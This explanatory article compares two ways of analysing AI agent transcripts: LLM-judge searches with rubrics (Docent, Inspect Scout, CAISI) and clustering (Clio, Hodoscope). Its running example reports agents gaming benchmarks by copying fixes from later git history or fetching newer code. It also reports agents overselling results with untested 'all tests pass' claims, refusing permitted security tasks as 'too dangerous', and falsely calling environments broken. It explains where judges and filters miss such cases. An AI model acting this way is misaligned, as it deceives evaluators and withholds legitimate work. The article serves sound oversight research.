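# Hypothesis-driven search and bottom-up clustering of AI transcripts: two ways to find unexpected behaviour

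## What are the two strategies, and what are they looking for?

Transcript analysis is the study of records of AI systems' work. AI developers and testing institutes use it to learn how the systems behave and to catch unplanned behaviour. They have more records than people can read, so they use language models to do much of the reading, in two main ways. In hypothesis-driven search, an investigator describes a behaviour in advance and has a model check every record for it. In bottom-up clustering, software groups the records by similarity, and the investigator then examines the groups.

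A case from software testing shows why the choice matters. An AI agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as a command line, is asked to fix a bug reported in a real open-source project. The test's designers have rolled the project back to a point before human programmers fixed the bug. But the project is stored in git, a system that keeps every saved version of the code. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the history still includes versions saved after that point, up to the day the designers copied the project, unless somebody removes them. So the agent lists the history, finds the later version that contains the fix, and copies it. The tests pass, and the agent gets full marks without having worked out the fix itself.

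Nobody had thought to check for this. According to NIST, the US standards institute, users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of this type, discovered agents doing it. The lookup is also easy to overlook because programmers consult version history all the time. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such lookup to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it the report that described the exploit. They argue that a model may miss a type of misbehaviour it hasn't been told about, so nobody can count on it to catch one.

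### Why nobody reads them all

A transcript is the full record of one conversation or one agent run. It includes the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the model's replies, any reasoning the model writes out, its tool calls (the commands it issues) and their results, such as file contents or error messages. The logs usually also include timestamps, token counts and, in a test, the agent's score, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and six other organisations. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The corpus is the set of all transcripts under study.

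In the version-history case, the evidence is one tool call and its result, a few lines in a run that may have hundreds of steps. The final answer and score look the same as an honest agent's, so someone has to examine the intermediate steps.

Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript in a large dataset impractical. In their worked example, they ran 400 attempts at a set of security challenges and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each. The numbers are even larger for chatbots. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) refer to millions of messages a day.

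Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 agent transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, and in 50 of them (0.5%) the agent copies the fix from the version history. That rate is realistic. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, found a similar one when OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer, already repaired version of the code in 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks (0.4%).

The invented corpus comes to 500 million tokens, roughly 375 million words. At 250 words a minute one person would need 25,000 hours, more than twelve working years. Reading a random sample helps less than one might hope. A hundred transcripts would take 250 hours, and the chance that they include even one of the 50 cases is

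$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39.$$

To raise that chance to 95%, the reader needs to read about 600 transcripts, which would take 1,500 hours. A reader who opens the right transcript will still miss the behaviour if they think the lookup is routine.

### Two ways to hand over the reading

In hypothesis-driven search, an investigator describes a behaviour in advance and has a language model check every transcript for it. The description is a rubric, a written definition of the behaviour with a procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows it. A rubric for the version-history case could require a yes if the agent viewed or copied code saved after the date of the bug report, and a no if it looked only at older versions. The model that applies the rubric is called the judge. For one of the 50 runs, the judge might answer yes and cite the command that opened the later version. Docent, a tool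 from the research lab Transluce, takes a similar approach.

In bottom-up clustering, software groups the transcripts, or the single actions inside them, by similarity, without being given a behaviour to look for. A person or a model names the groups afterwards. To compare texts, the software turns each one into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. "Search the commit log for the fix" and "look through the project history for a patch" would get neighbouring embeddings, while "install a missing package" would get a more distant one. A cluster is a group of texts whose embeddings lie near one another. The 50 history lookups might form one if they resemble each other more than they resemble everything else the agents did. Anthropic's Clio clusters whole conversations, and Hodoscope, from Carnegie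 Mellon University, clusters agents' actions.

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) contrasts the tool it announces with "top-down" safety methods, which rely on knowing what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction in a related field, the study of what language models represent internally. They separate tasks where the concept is an input, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks where it is an output, such as finding which concepts predict that people will click on a headline.

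Their definition counts a concept as "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone who works on coding agents knows what the git log is, but the researchers had not considered that an agent might take the answer from it.

### Prevalence, precision and two kinds of recall

Three numbers describe how common a behaviour is and how well a method finds it. Prevalence is the share of transcripts in a corpus that show the behaviour, here 50 out of 10,000. Recall is the share of true cases that the method finds. A judge that flags 40 of the 50 has a recall of 80%. Precision is the share of the method's reported cases that are true. If the same judge flags 160 transcripts in total, its precision is 40 out of 160, or 25%. Accuracy is nearly useless at such a low prevalence, because a judge that answered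 no for every transcript would be right 99.5% of the time.

Prevalence also depends on the unit counted. In one of their test sets, Zhong and colleagues found that 79 of 4,006 actions (2.0%) involved the git log. The share of transcripts could be much higher or lower, depending on whether many agents made one lookup each or a few agents made many.

Recall is also ambiguous, which matters more for comparing the two strategies. It can mean the share of instances of one kind of behaviour that a method finds, as in the 40 out of 50, or the share of *kinds* of behaviour that it finds at all. A judge with a perfect rubric for history copying finds all 50 instances but no other kind of misbehaviour. A clustering run that shows a reviewer three of the 50 has found that kind of behaviour, even though its instance recall is 6%.

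Researchers in information retrieval met this problem decades ago. NIST's *Summary of Changes*, a set of slides on its search-engine evaluations, lists the two measures together, one based on relevant documents "even if duplicates" and one on unique instances of the information that the searcher needs. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, gave the measure for kinds an exact form. If a topic has $n$ subtopics and a system returns a ranked list of documents $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, then

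$$\text{subtopic recall at } K = \frac{\left|\,\bigcup_{i=1}^{K} \text{subtopics}(d_i)\,\right|}{n},$$

that is, the share of subtopics that at least one of the first $K$ documents covers. One of their topics asked for present-day applications of robotics, and NIST's assessors had identified 35 of them, from spot welding to stock control. A system that returned twenty articles about spot welding would score twenty relevant documents and a subtopic recall of 1 in 35, about 3%.

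Recall of kinds is hard to measure because the total number of kinds is unknown. An evaluator can estimate how many instances of one known behaviour a corpus contains by having people label a sample that includes transcripts the judge did not flag, but no comparable procedure produces a complete list of kinds. Zhai and colleagues relied on the assessors' lists, and they concede that the size of a subtopic is "inevitably vague and subjective".

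The same difficulty arises with agents. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, built software that derives categories from agent transcripts without a starting list, and compared its output with failure types that human experts had written down for three benchmarks. The software recovered between 73.7% and 90.9% of the experts' types. It also produced some that were not on the experts' list, such as an agent taking no action when the task calls for one. The percentages therefore measure agreement with that incomplete list.

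### Discovery and measurement

One convincing transcript is enough to discover that a behaviour exists, even if the method misses many others. Measuring how often the behaviour occurs requires a definition that stays the same for every transcript and some idea of how many cases the method misses.

The version-history loophole went through both stages in order. Users noticed it first. The SWE-bench project publishes the transcripts behind its leaderboard, as NIST notes, so people could then work out how far the loophole had affected the results. CAISI also searched its own old transcripts for the behaviour because other users had reported it. By 2026 Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, had measured the behaviour in a newer model, Opus 4.8 Max, which extracted the fix from the git history in 9% of runs.

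People at CAISI confirmed each successful case of cheating that the centre reported, which removes false alarms, but the centre warns that its tool may have missed others. A confirmed count is therefore a minimum. If the evaluator of the invented corpus confirms 40 cases and knows that the judge's recall is 80%, the best estimate of the true number is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Without knowing the recall, the evaluator can report only "at least 40".

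Dubois and colleagues also distinguish discovery from measurement, writing that exploring transcripts does not by itself amount to rigorous evidence. In their example, agents had scored oddly low on the security challenges, so the team read a handful of transcripts and found agents declining to continue because a step was "too dangerous". The team then searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which turned up a few more cases but missed refusals worded differently. Finally, they defined several types of refusal and used a judge to count them. The team discovered the refusals by reading, and the judge measured them better than the keyword search had.

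Because their aim is discovery, Zhong and colleagues evaluate Hodoscope by how many actions a reviewer has to inspect before reaching the first confirmed problem, rather than by precision and recall. They describe the tool as serving the step before a search with Docent or a similar system, when somebody works out what to search for. The size of a cluster can't replace that later search as a measure of prevalence, because nobody has checked that every member of the cluster shows the behaviour, or that every case in the corpus ended up inside it.

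### Where the contrast comes from

Neither strategy began with AI. Librarians have long spoken of "known-item" searches, in which the reader already knows which book to ask for. Marchionini (2006), in *Exploratory Search*, classed these as "lookup", which starts from a carefully specified query and needs little inspection of the results. He distinguished lookup from searching to learn or investigate, which mixes queries with browsing and takes many rounds. In the same journal issue, White, Kules and colleagues (2006), in *Supporting Exploratory Search*, gave the example of someone who would like to find enjoyable classical music but does not know what Beethoven or Berlioz sounds like. That person may not know what to type into a search engine.

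Marchionini's answer relied on displays that let people choose from what is there without having to specify what they want, and he mentions search engines that already grouped their results into clusters. Tamkin and colleagues cite his article as a source for Clio's design. They intend Clio for "unknown unknowns", the uses and risks that a developer did not anticipate.

Sociologists had made a similar distinction forty years earlier in analysing interviews and field notes. They code this material by attaching category labels to passages. In deductive coding the categories come from a hypothesis the researcher already holds, and in inductive coding they come from the material. Glaser (1965), in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, argued that coding all the data before analysing it suited testing hypotheses but hindered discovering them. He proposed that the analyst instead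 compare each new incident with earlier ones under the same label and let the categories change along the way. He and his colleagues used this method to study how nurses responded to dying patients, and arrived at the category "social loss", the nurses' sense of how great a loss a patient's death would be to family, occupation or society.

Glaser acknowledged that analysts using his method code only enough material to suggest a theory, too little to test one, and that two analysts working separately on the same data may reach different results. His article became a chapter of *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), where he and Anselm Strauss complained that sociology neglected "the prior step" of finding out which concepts and hypotheses matter. Nearly sixty years later, Zhong and colleagues also use "prior step" to describe what Hodoscope does.

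Kelle's *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?* (2005) points out that Glaser and Strauss also accepted in the book that no researcher comes to the data as a blank slate. Kelle quotes a group of junior researchers who tried to work that way. They treated every word of their interviews as significant, coded all of it, and ended up with more material than they could handle. Someone using clustering software also has to decide what to attend to. In a system like Clio, they do this by choosing a facet, the one attribute of each transcript that the software extracts and groups by, such as the task the user asked for.

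## How does hypothesis-driven search work?

Anyone who runs a hypothesis-driven search has to write down what they are looking for. Most people recognise cheating when they see it, but few could define it well enough for someone else to apply the definition to 10,000 transcripts. Transluce warns in its instructions for Docent that judges read rubrics literally and inconsistently, and often focus on a phrase in a way its author never intended. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce says that even humans find it hard to agree on a definition of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them.

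### From a rough idea to a rubric

Docent offers a procedure that Transluce calls guided search. The user types a rough description, such as "Cases where the agent repeatedly calls a missing utility". A language model then reads a sample of transcripts and drafts a rubric, with steps for the judge to follow. In a chat beside the draft, the model explains how it interpreted the description and asks the user how to treat borderline cases. The user answers in ordinary language, and the model revises the draft. Once the user is satisfied, Docent applies the rubric across the corpus. Users who have labelled some transcripts by hand can also show the model where the judge's verdicts differed from their labels, and it will propose new wording for the rubric.

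Suppose the evaluator with 10,000 transcripts types "the agent copied the fix from the version history". CAISI found borderline cases, in which Claude Opus 4 had looked at later versions of the code in the history but never at the official fix. Those runs count if the rubric includes any look at later code, but if it requires the agent to have seen the fix, CAISI's count is zero.

OpenAI's o3 obtained newer code without using the git history. It fetched the current version from GitHub, or installed the latest release with pip, Python's package installer, and read the source. A judge whose rubric mentions only the version history should answer no, even though o3 was still reading newer code.

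The drafting model can raise only borderline cases that it finds in the sample or can generate itself. If 0.5% of transcripts contain a history copy, a sample of 20 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. For rare behaviours, the draft will therefore be based mostly on the user's description and the model's general knowledge.

A finished rubric can be several pages long. For example, a judge using the "overselling" rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* has to list the agent's claims of success, find the evidence for each, and then exclude a list of exceptions.

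### What the judge returns

According to Transluce, Docent builds a prompt for each transcript from the agent's run, the rubric and an output schema, which sets the answer's format. The default schema has a label, "match" or "no match", and an explanation with citations to the transcript. Users can replace the two labels with their own categories. In one of Transluce's sample answers, the judge's explanation is that an agent made a final attempt to decode an encrypted file, with a citation to block 49 of the transcript.

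Docent turns the citation into a link, so a reviewer can check the claim without reading the other blocks. A "no match" takes longer to check, because no single passage can prove that a behaviour is absent. Dubois and colleagues also recommend citations because judges sometimes report things that are clearly not in the transcript, and do so less often if they have to point to a passage.

### Analysis plans

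Transluce no longer recommends guided search as the main way to use Docent. In the 2026 version, the user asks a coding agent such as Claude Code a question, and the agent writes an analysis plan, a short Python program that Docent displays step by step. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains the change by noting that coding agents can analyse transcripts quickly but may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit a story, and that the final report does not show these problems. With a plan, the user can inspect every step and require Docent to wait for approval before it calls a model.

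A plan alternates between query steps and reading steps. A query step selects data with a read-only subset of SQL, the standard language for databases, and returns a table. A reading step inserts the contents of each row into a prompt and sends it to a language model. Transluce points out that the query therefore controls both the number of model calls and the data included in each. The prompt can contain a rubric, in which case the model acts as a judge.

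Transluce's demonstration searches for cheating on SWE-rebench, another benchmark of real software problems. The query selects 200 runs in which the agent solved its task, and GPT-5.5 checks each one in the reading step. Restricting the search to solved tasks makes sense for finding out whether cheating has inflated the scores, but it excludes every failed attempt to cheat. On CAISI's benchmarks, failed attempts appeared to be much more common than successful ones.

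Transluce's *Analysis Plans* works through a longer example in four steps:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts from the corpus.
2. A reading step sends each of them to GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, with the instruction to summarise any mistakes the agent made in one or two sentences. This takes 100 calls.
3. A second query gathers the 100 summaries into a single row.
4. A second reading step sends that row to GPT-5.5, a larger model, which sorts the summaries into 5 to 10 categories. Because the table has only one row, this takes one call.

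Docent saves the results of each step and reuses them unless the step's inputs change. A user can get different categories with one more model call, but if they change the question about mistakes, Docent has to read all 100 transcripts again.

The example is a search that asks a broad question and then sorts the answers. The last step resembles bottom-up clustering because nobody supplied the categories, but the model that read the transcripts was instructed to report mistakes, and the model that grouped them received only those reports. Suppose one of the 100 agents copied its fix from the version history. The fix passed the tests, so a model examining the lookup routine would report no mistake, and the copying could not appear in any category.

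Docent has combined search and clustering, in that order, from the start. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, in which users typically clustered the results of a search. Docent extracted a short text on how each transcript matched the query, a large model proposed the groups, and a smaller model assigned each text to one of them.

Transluce notes that each step can cite only its direct inputs, so the fourth step can cite a summary but not the passage behind it. To check a category, the user has to trace the summary back to that passage through the second step. The list of categories does not show how many transcripts belong to each one. To get those counts, the evaluator could add a step in which a judge reads every transcript and assigns it to one of the categories.

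The user also decides how much of each transcript the model reads. A query can select only part of it, such as the last five messages or the few messages around an error. The model then has less to read, but if it reads only the end of a run, it will miss a history lookup near the beginning.

By default the model sees all the messages and none of the metadata, such as the agent's score. CAISI found with its own system that this information can matter. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the judges had trouble telling from the transcript whether an agent had succeeded, so the team added the result to the prompt. The judges also raised false alarms about capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string, but became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. In the version-history case, a judge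 can't tell whether a version is later than the bug report unless its prompt includes the report's date.

### Narrow and broad queries

A query can be narrow, describing a particular act such as viewing code saved after the bug report, or broad, naming a whole class such as "cases of cheating" and leaving the judge to decide what belongs in it. Transluce advises users to write a detailed rubric from the start if they know exactly what they are looking for. Otherwise, it recommends starting with a broad query, reading the first results and refining the rubric from there.

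Meng and colleagues used Docent to study GPT-4o's runs on InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag challenges at roughly secondary-school level. The agent had solved 68.6% of them. They first had Docent group the reasons the agent got stuck, and saw that many runs involved missing software. They then asked more narrowly which unavailable tools the agent had tried to use, and used the answers to decide what to install. With those packages and internet access, the agent solved 78% of the challenges.

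The researchers asked a broad question about agents getting stuck. It led them to discover the problem of missing software, which nobody had named in advance, because missing software makes an agent get stuck.

CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" judges. A person can discard a false alarm but will probably never see a case the judge missed. One simple instruction was to flag any internet search. CAISI also gave the judge the expected solution and had it flag every successful solution that differed. Staff then read the flagged transcripts and used them to write lists for each benchmark of what should and should not count.

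The instruction to flag differing solutions is unusual because it doesn't describe any type of cheating. It can catch tricks nobody has thought of, provided they lead to a different solution. But if the judge compares only the finished code, it could miss an agent that copied the official fix from the git history, because the two would match exactly.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the final rubrics list known types of cheating for each benchmark, plus an "other" category for anything that fits none of them. Three models apply the rubric independently, and each rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The published results include detections with an average confidence of 5 or more. Disagreements between the models helped the team find rules that needed clearer wording.

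An "other" category, like any broad query, depends on what the judge already classifies as cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 classified a history lookup as routine work, so it would presumably have returned "no match" for the query "cases of cheating".

### Inspect Scout

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs built a second tool of this type, Inspect Scout. Scout is open source and extends Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. Users write scanners, which are functions that process part of a transcript and return a result such as yes or no, a number or a category. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions existing scanners for refusals, for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and for commands that failed because a tool was unavailable.

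A model-based scanner uses a language model as a judge to answer a question about a transcript. In the example in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the question is whether the assistant refused the user's request. Scout numbers the messages and puts them in a standard prompt with the question. The prompt calls for an explanation that cites message numbers, with the answer on the last line. In the two-message sample conversation, a user wants help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant declines. The judge answers yes and cites the second message.

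By default, Scout removes system messages, which contain the developer's standing instructions, from the transcript before passing it to the judge. If the rule against looking at later code appears only in a system message, the judge's copy won't show that the agent broke a rule unless the user changes this setting.

A pattern-based scanner does not use a model. Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner* describes a function that counts how often given words occur and returns each occurrence with up to 50 characters of context on either side. It can also use regular expressions to find any text of a given form, such as a web address or phone number. Unlike a judge, a pattern-based scanner always produces the same result for the same input.

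Other researchers have built on these parts. For example, *Transect* (2026) uses Scout's scanners to turn one long agent run into an account of its labelled activities, with each label linked to the turns it describes.

### Checking the judge

The institute's pipeline has seven stages, from defining the purpose to using the results. The sixth is validation, which compares the scanner's answers with human labels. Before that, the evaluator tries the scanner on perhaps ten transcripts, then twenty, and corrects the rubric along the way. During these trials, Dubois and colleagues found that their refusal judge sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the agent's attempt, so they clarified the judge's task in the prompt.

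To validate the judge, people label a set of transcripts, ideally without knowing the judge's answers. If the scanner reports only the cases it finds, the set must also include transcripts it did not flag, to reveal any it missed. For rare behaviours, which may not appear in an ordinary sample, Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags all internet use, and labelling its results by hand.

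Their own scanner sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, in which the agent never attempts the task. In a test on 400 transcripts, it detected whether the agent refused with an F1 score of 0.998 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). It chose the correct category 99.0% of the time. It isn't clear which model was used as the judge, because the paper names GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next.

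Despite these high scores, the definition of indirect refusal missed some cases. When the team reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or the environment was broken, so they added this behaviour to the definition and ran the scanner again. A judge can agree almost perfectly with human labels even when both follow a definition that needs changing. The researchers also did the labelling themselves, and they considered refusals fairly objective. For qualities such as harmfulness, they recommend several raters because people will often disagree.

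The choice of metric matters too. Scout's summary shows balanced accuracy, according to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*. This is the average of recall and specificity, the share of transcripts without the behaviour that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. A judge that always answers no would score only 50%, so the measure is less misleading than plain accuracy. But consider the judge that flags 160 of the 10,000 transcripts and finds 40 of the 50 true cases. It wrongly flags 120 of the 9,950 others, so its balanced accuracy is

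$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{40}{50} + \frac{9830}{9950}\right) \approx 0.89.$$

That looks respectable, although three out of four of its flags are false. Scout also reports precision, which the evaluator needs to check when the behaviour is rare.

A validation result applies only to one combination of rubric, prompt and judge model. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a Scout scanner that checks whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its final answer. Its developers tried DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges and found that the choice affected the results. They used a single judge for all the models under study to keep every measurement on the same scale. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole scanner whenever the judge model changes.

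### Why not just search for words?

Keyword search takes little compute because the computer only compares characters. Embedding retrieval needs a model, but the model processes each text only once. The software stores the resulting embeddings, embeds each new query, and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A judge has to read the transcripts again for every new question. In the invented corpus, that means reading 500 million tokens to look for history copying, and another 500 million if the evaluator later wants to look for altered tests. Putting both questions in one prompt would avoid the second reading, but Dubois and colleagues list it as an open question how well judges handle several behaviours at once.

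UK AISI recommends pattern matching when the evaluator only needs to find specific text, and a model for more nuanced judgements. The version-history case needs both. A search for "git log" finds the agents that used this command to consult the history, including those that did so legitimately. A model then has to separate the legitimate uses from the rest by identifying the date of the version each command displayed and comparing it with the date of the bug report.

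Keyword searches also fail when the wording varies, as Dubois and colleagues found with refusals. Embeddings handle such variation better, but they capture what a text is about, which may not settle whether the agent misbehaved. The sentence "All tests pass" has the same embedding whether or not the agent ran the tests. To recognise the false claim, a reader has to notice that the test command is missing from the rest of the transcript, which neither a keyword search nor a search for similar text will reveal.

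The length of transcripts is another difficulty. If the software makes one embedding of a whole 50,000-token transcript, a single history lookup will hardly change that embedding. If it embeds each action separately, the lookup is easier to find, but its embedding won't include the bug report that makes it suspicious.

Evaluators use cheap methods to decide which transcripts deserve a closer look. For its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found unprompted misbehaviour through abnormal scores, keyword searches and manual review. An evaluator who sends the judge only transcripts that contain "git log" or "git show" will pay for far fewer readings. But this filter could miss an agent that downloads the newer code from GitHub, as o3 did, because the agent may never type either command. The judge would then never see the transcript,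 however good its rubric is.

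## How does bottom-up clustering work?

An evaluator who clusters transcripts doesn't need to think of `git log`, GitHub or pip in advance. They still have to decide what the software should compare, because two transcripts can be alike in one way but not another. For example, two agents may have fixed the same bug, one by working out the fix and the other by copying it.

Clio compares short summaries of whole conversations, and Hodoscope compares single actions. AutoTraceGT, which Lu and colleagues modelled on grounded theory, has language models label what happens in each transcript and then sort the labels into categories.

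### Clio: from a conversation to a summary

Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to show Anthropic how people use Claude without anyone having to read their conversations. Anthropic (2026) has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, but its basic steps have stayed the same since 2024. Anthropic also let three outside research groups run studies with it, each on about 250,000 conversations. One of them, METR, studied sessions with the coding agent Claude Code.

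A run starts with a random sample of conversations. If the team draws conversations directly, long and short ones have the same chance of selection. For some analyses, they instead drew Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations containing them, which favours long conversations. The team can also screen the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. For a run before the 2024 US elections, they kept only conversations related to US politics or voting, so that run began with a small hypothesis-driven search.

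Next, a model reads each conversation and answers one or more questions about it. The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. Each question defines a facet. For the request facet, the question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", and the model must answer in at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details.

One user in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, asked how to solve "gpu consume" while fine-tuning a language model. The summary was that the user wanted code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption during fine-tuning. Other facets have short answers, such as the language of the conversation, the number of turns, or a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning the content is. Analysts use these short answers to sort and colour the clusters, but Clio doesn't cluster the answers themselves.

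The clustering uses only the summaries, so a detail that the model leaves out of them can't influence the groups. With the request facet, for example, a transcript in which the agent copied its fix from the version history would be grouped with other bug-fix transcripts.

### k-means by hand

An embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each summary into 768 numbers. Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that divides a set of points into $k$ clusters. The user chooses $k$. The algorithm looks for the division that minimises

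$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $C_j$ is the set of points in cluster $j$, $x$ is one of those points, $\mu_j$ is the cluster's centre (the average of its points), and $\lVert x - \mu_j \rVert$ is the distance between the two. The sum is small when every point lies close to the centre of its own cluster.

The procedure is simple enough to do by hand if each embedding has one number instead of 768. Suppose four users want to fix a crash (position 1), fix a rounding error (2), draft a cover letter (8) and draft a wedding toast (11). Let $k$ be 2 and the starting centres be 1 and 2.

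1. Assign each point to the nearest centre. The crash goes to the first cluster, and the other three requests go to the second.
2. Move each centre to the average of its points. The first stays at 1, and the second moves to (2 + 8 + 11) ÷ 3 = 7. The sum of squared distances is 0 + 25 + 1 + 16 = 42.
3. Assign the points again. The rounding error is now 1 away from the first centre and 5 away from the second, so it switches clusters.
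4. Move the centres again, to 1.5 and 9.5. The sum falls to 5. No point is closer to the other centre, so the algorithm stops.

The result is a coding cluster and a writing cluster. With $k$ set to 3, the best division keeps the two coding requests together and puts the cover letter and the toast in separate clusters, for a sum of 0.5. But if the starting centres are at 1, 2 and 8, the algorithm stops with the coding requests in separate clusters and the writing requests together, for a sum of 4.5. It stops there because each point is already closest to the centre of its own cluster. Programs commonly reduce this risk by spreading out the starting centres or trying several sets of them.

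K-means puts every transcript in a cluster, so a one-of-a-kind transcript joins whichever cluster is nearest. In the example, which has two clusters, the wedding toast has to share one with the cover letter. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that rare topics may end up in poor groupings, but they found that k-means worked "surprisingly well" even though conversations vary continuously rather than forming well-separated clumps.

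Cluster boundaries are partly arbitrary, so two runs on the same data produce different clusters (Anthropic, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). Small differences in how Claude words its summaries can also split one topic across several clusters. Each conversation goes into exactly one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

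### How many clusters, and how small?

Tamkin and colleagues choose a larger $k$ for a larger sample, and it can reach many thousands. They don't publish the exact values, because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity the network could generate without forming its own cluster in Clio.

The paper's cost estimate assumes 100,000 conversations and 100 conversations per cluster, which makes 1,000 clusters. At the same ratio, the invented corpus of 10,000 agent transcripts would have about 100 clusters. Even if a facet captured the 50 history copies, they would fill only half of an average cluster, which they might share with 50 other transcripts.

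To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't give a number for either minimum. Anthropic says it merges some clusters that are too small to publish alone, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. It also says it plans to raise the minimums substantially.

These limits would seriously hinder a search for rare misbehaviour, so Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without them. The staff can also trace a cluster back to individual accounts, which ordinary users of the tool can't do.

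### Naming the clusters and building the hierarchy

k-means produces groups without names. To name a cluster, Clio gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a random sample of 50 summaries from inside it, along with the 50 summaries outside it that lie closest to its centre. The outside summaries help the model choose a specific name. If they too concern job applications, for instance, "help with a job application" won't distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The model writes a description of two sentences and a name of at most ten words. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, it bases both on 5% of the members. Another model call then checks the name and description for private information, except in safety runs.

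A list of 1,000 names is still too long to browse, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Each new level takes five steps:

1. Clio embeds the names and descriptions and uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, because the full list may not fit into one prompt. A thousand clusters make 25 neighbourhoods.
2. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposes broader categories. It also sees the nearest clusters from outside, so that topics on a border don't get counted twice or left out.
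3. Claude removes duplicates from the combined list of proposals.
4. Claude assigns each cluster to the category that fits it best. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time so that their order doesn't affect the choice.
5. Claude renames each category according to the clusters that ended up in it.

The number of categories shrinks by the same factor at every level:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}.$$

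Here $n_l$ is the target number of clusters at level $l$, $n_{\text{base}}$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are the numbers at the bottom and top levels, and $L$ is the number of levels. If three levels go from 1,000 clusters to 10, the factor between levels is $(10/1000)^{1/2} = 1/10$, so the target for the middle level is 100. The prompts let Claude deviate from the target by up to half.

In the WildChat run, the question about GPU consumption went into a cluster on technical guidance for developing language models. One level up, it was in "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", and at the top level it was in "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A question about which everyday concepts are metaphysically real ended up in the same top-level category. Because the top-level categories are so broad, an analyst has to open the lower levels to find anything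 unusual.

Clio can also display the conversations as points on a two-dimensional map. The map is only for browsing, because k-means has already formed the clusters from the full 768 numbers. Hodoscope relies much more on its map.

### Hodoscope: from a transcript to a map of actions

Hodoscope needs at least two groups of transcripts, such as several models on the same benchmark or one model under two sets of conditions. Zhong and colleagues reason that misbehaviour is usually spread unevenly across groups. A stronger model may have learned a trick that weaker ones don't use, or one benchmark may have a loophole that the others lack. The software therefore looks for actions that are more common in one group than in the rest.

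Bottom-up clustering starts by splitting each transcript into actions, each a single tool call and its result. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. When an agent printed lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a widely used web framework, the desired summary was "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by "For inspecting surrounding logic". The prompt rules out mentioning Django or the content of those lines, and requires the model to describe a failed action as a failure.

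The summaries are meant to make actions group by purpose. Without them, actions might group by project, with Django actions in one place and actions on SymPy, a mathematics library, in another. A history lookup in any project might become "Viewed the commit history / For finding an earlier fix". Zhong and colleagues tuned the prompt on 19 ordinary pairs of actions and results, none involving cheating, until similar actions in different projects had similar embeddings.

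The default embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers. t-SNE then places every action on a two-dimensional map, generally putting actions with similar numbers near each other. Distances between far-apart regions on the map are less meaningful. A group with many more actions than the others would dominate the layout, so Hodoscope adds slightly shifted copies of points from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. It removes the copies before the next step.

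### The density difference

Hodoscope now estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill over every point in a group and averages the hills. Because this is an average, a group of 8,000 actions has no advantage over a group of 4,000. The width of the hills is

$$h = 1.06 \cdot \min(\sigma_x, \sigma_y) \cdot n^{-1/5},$$

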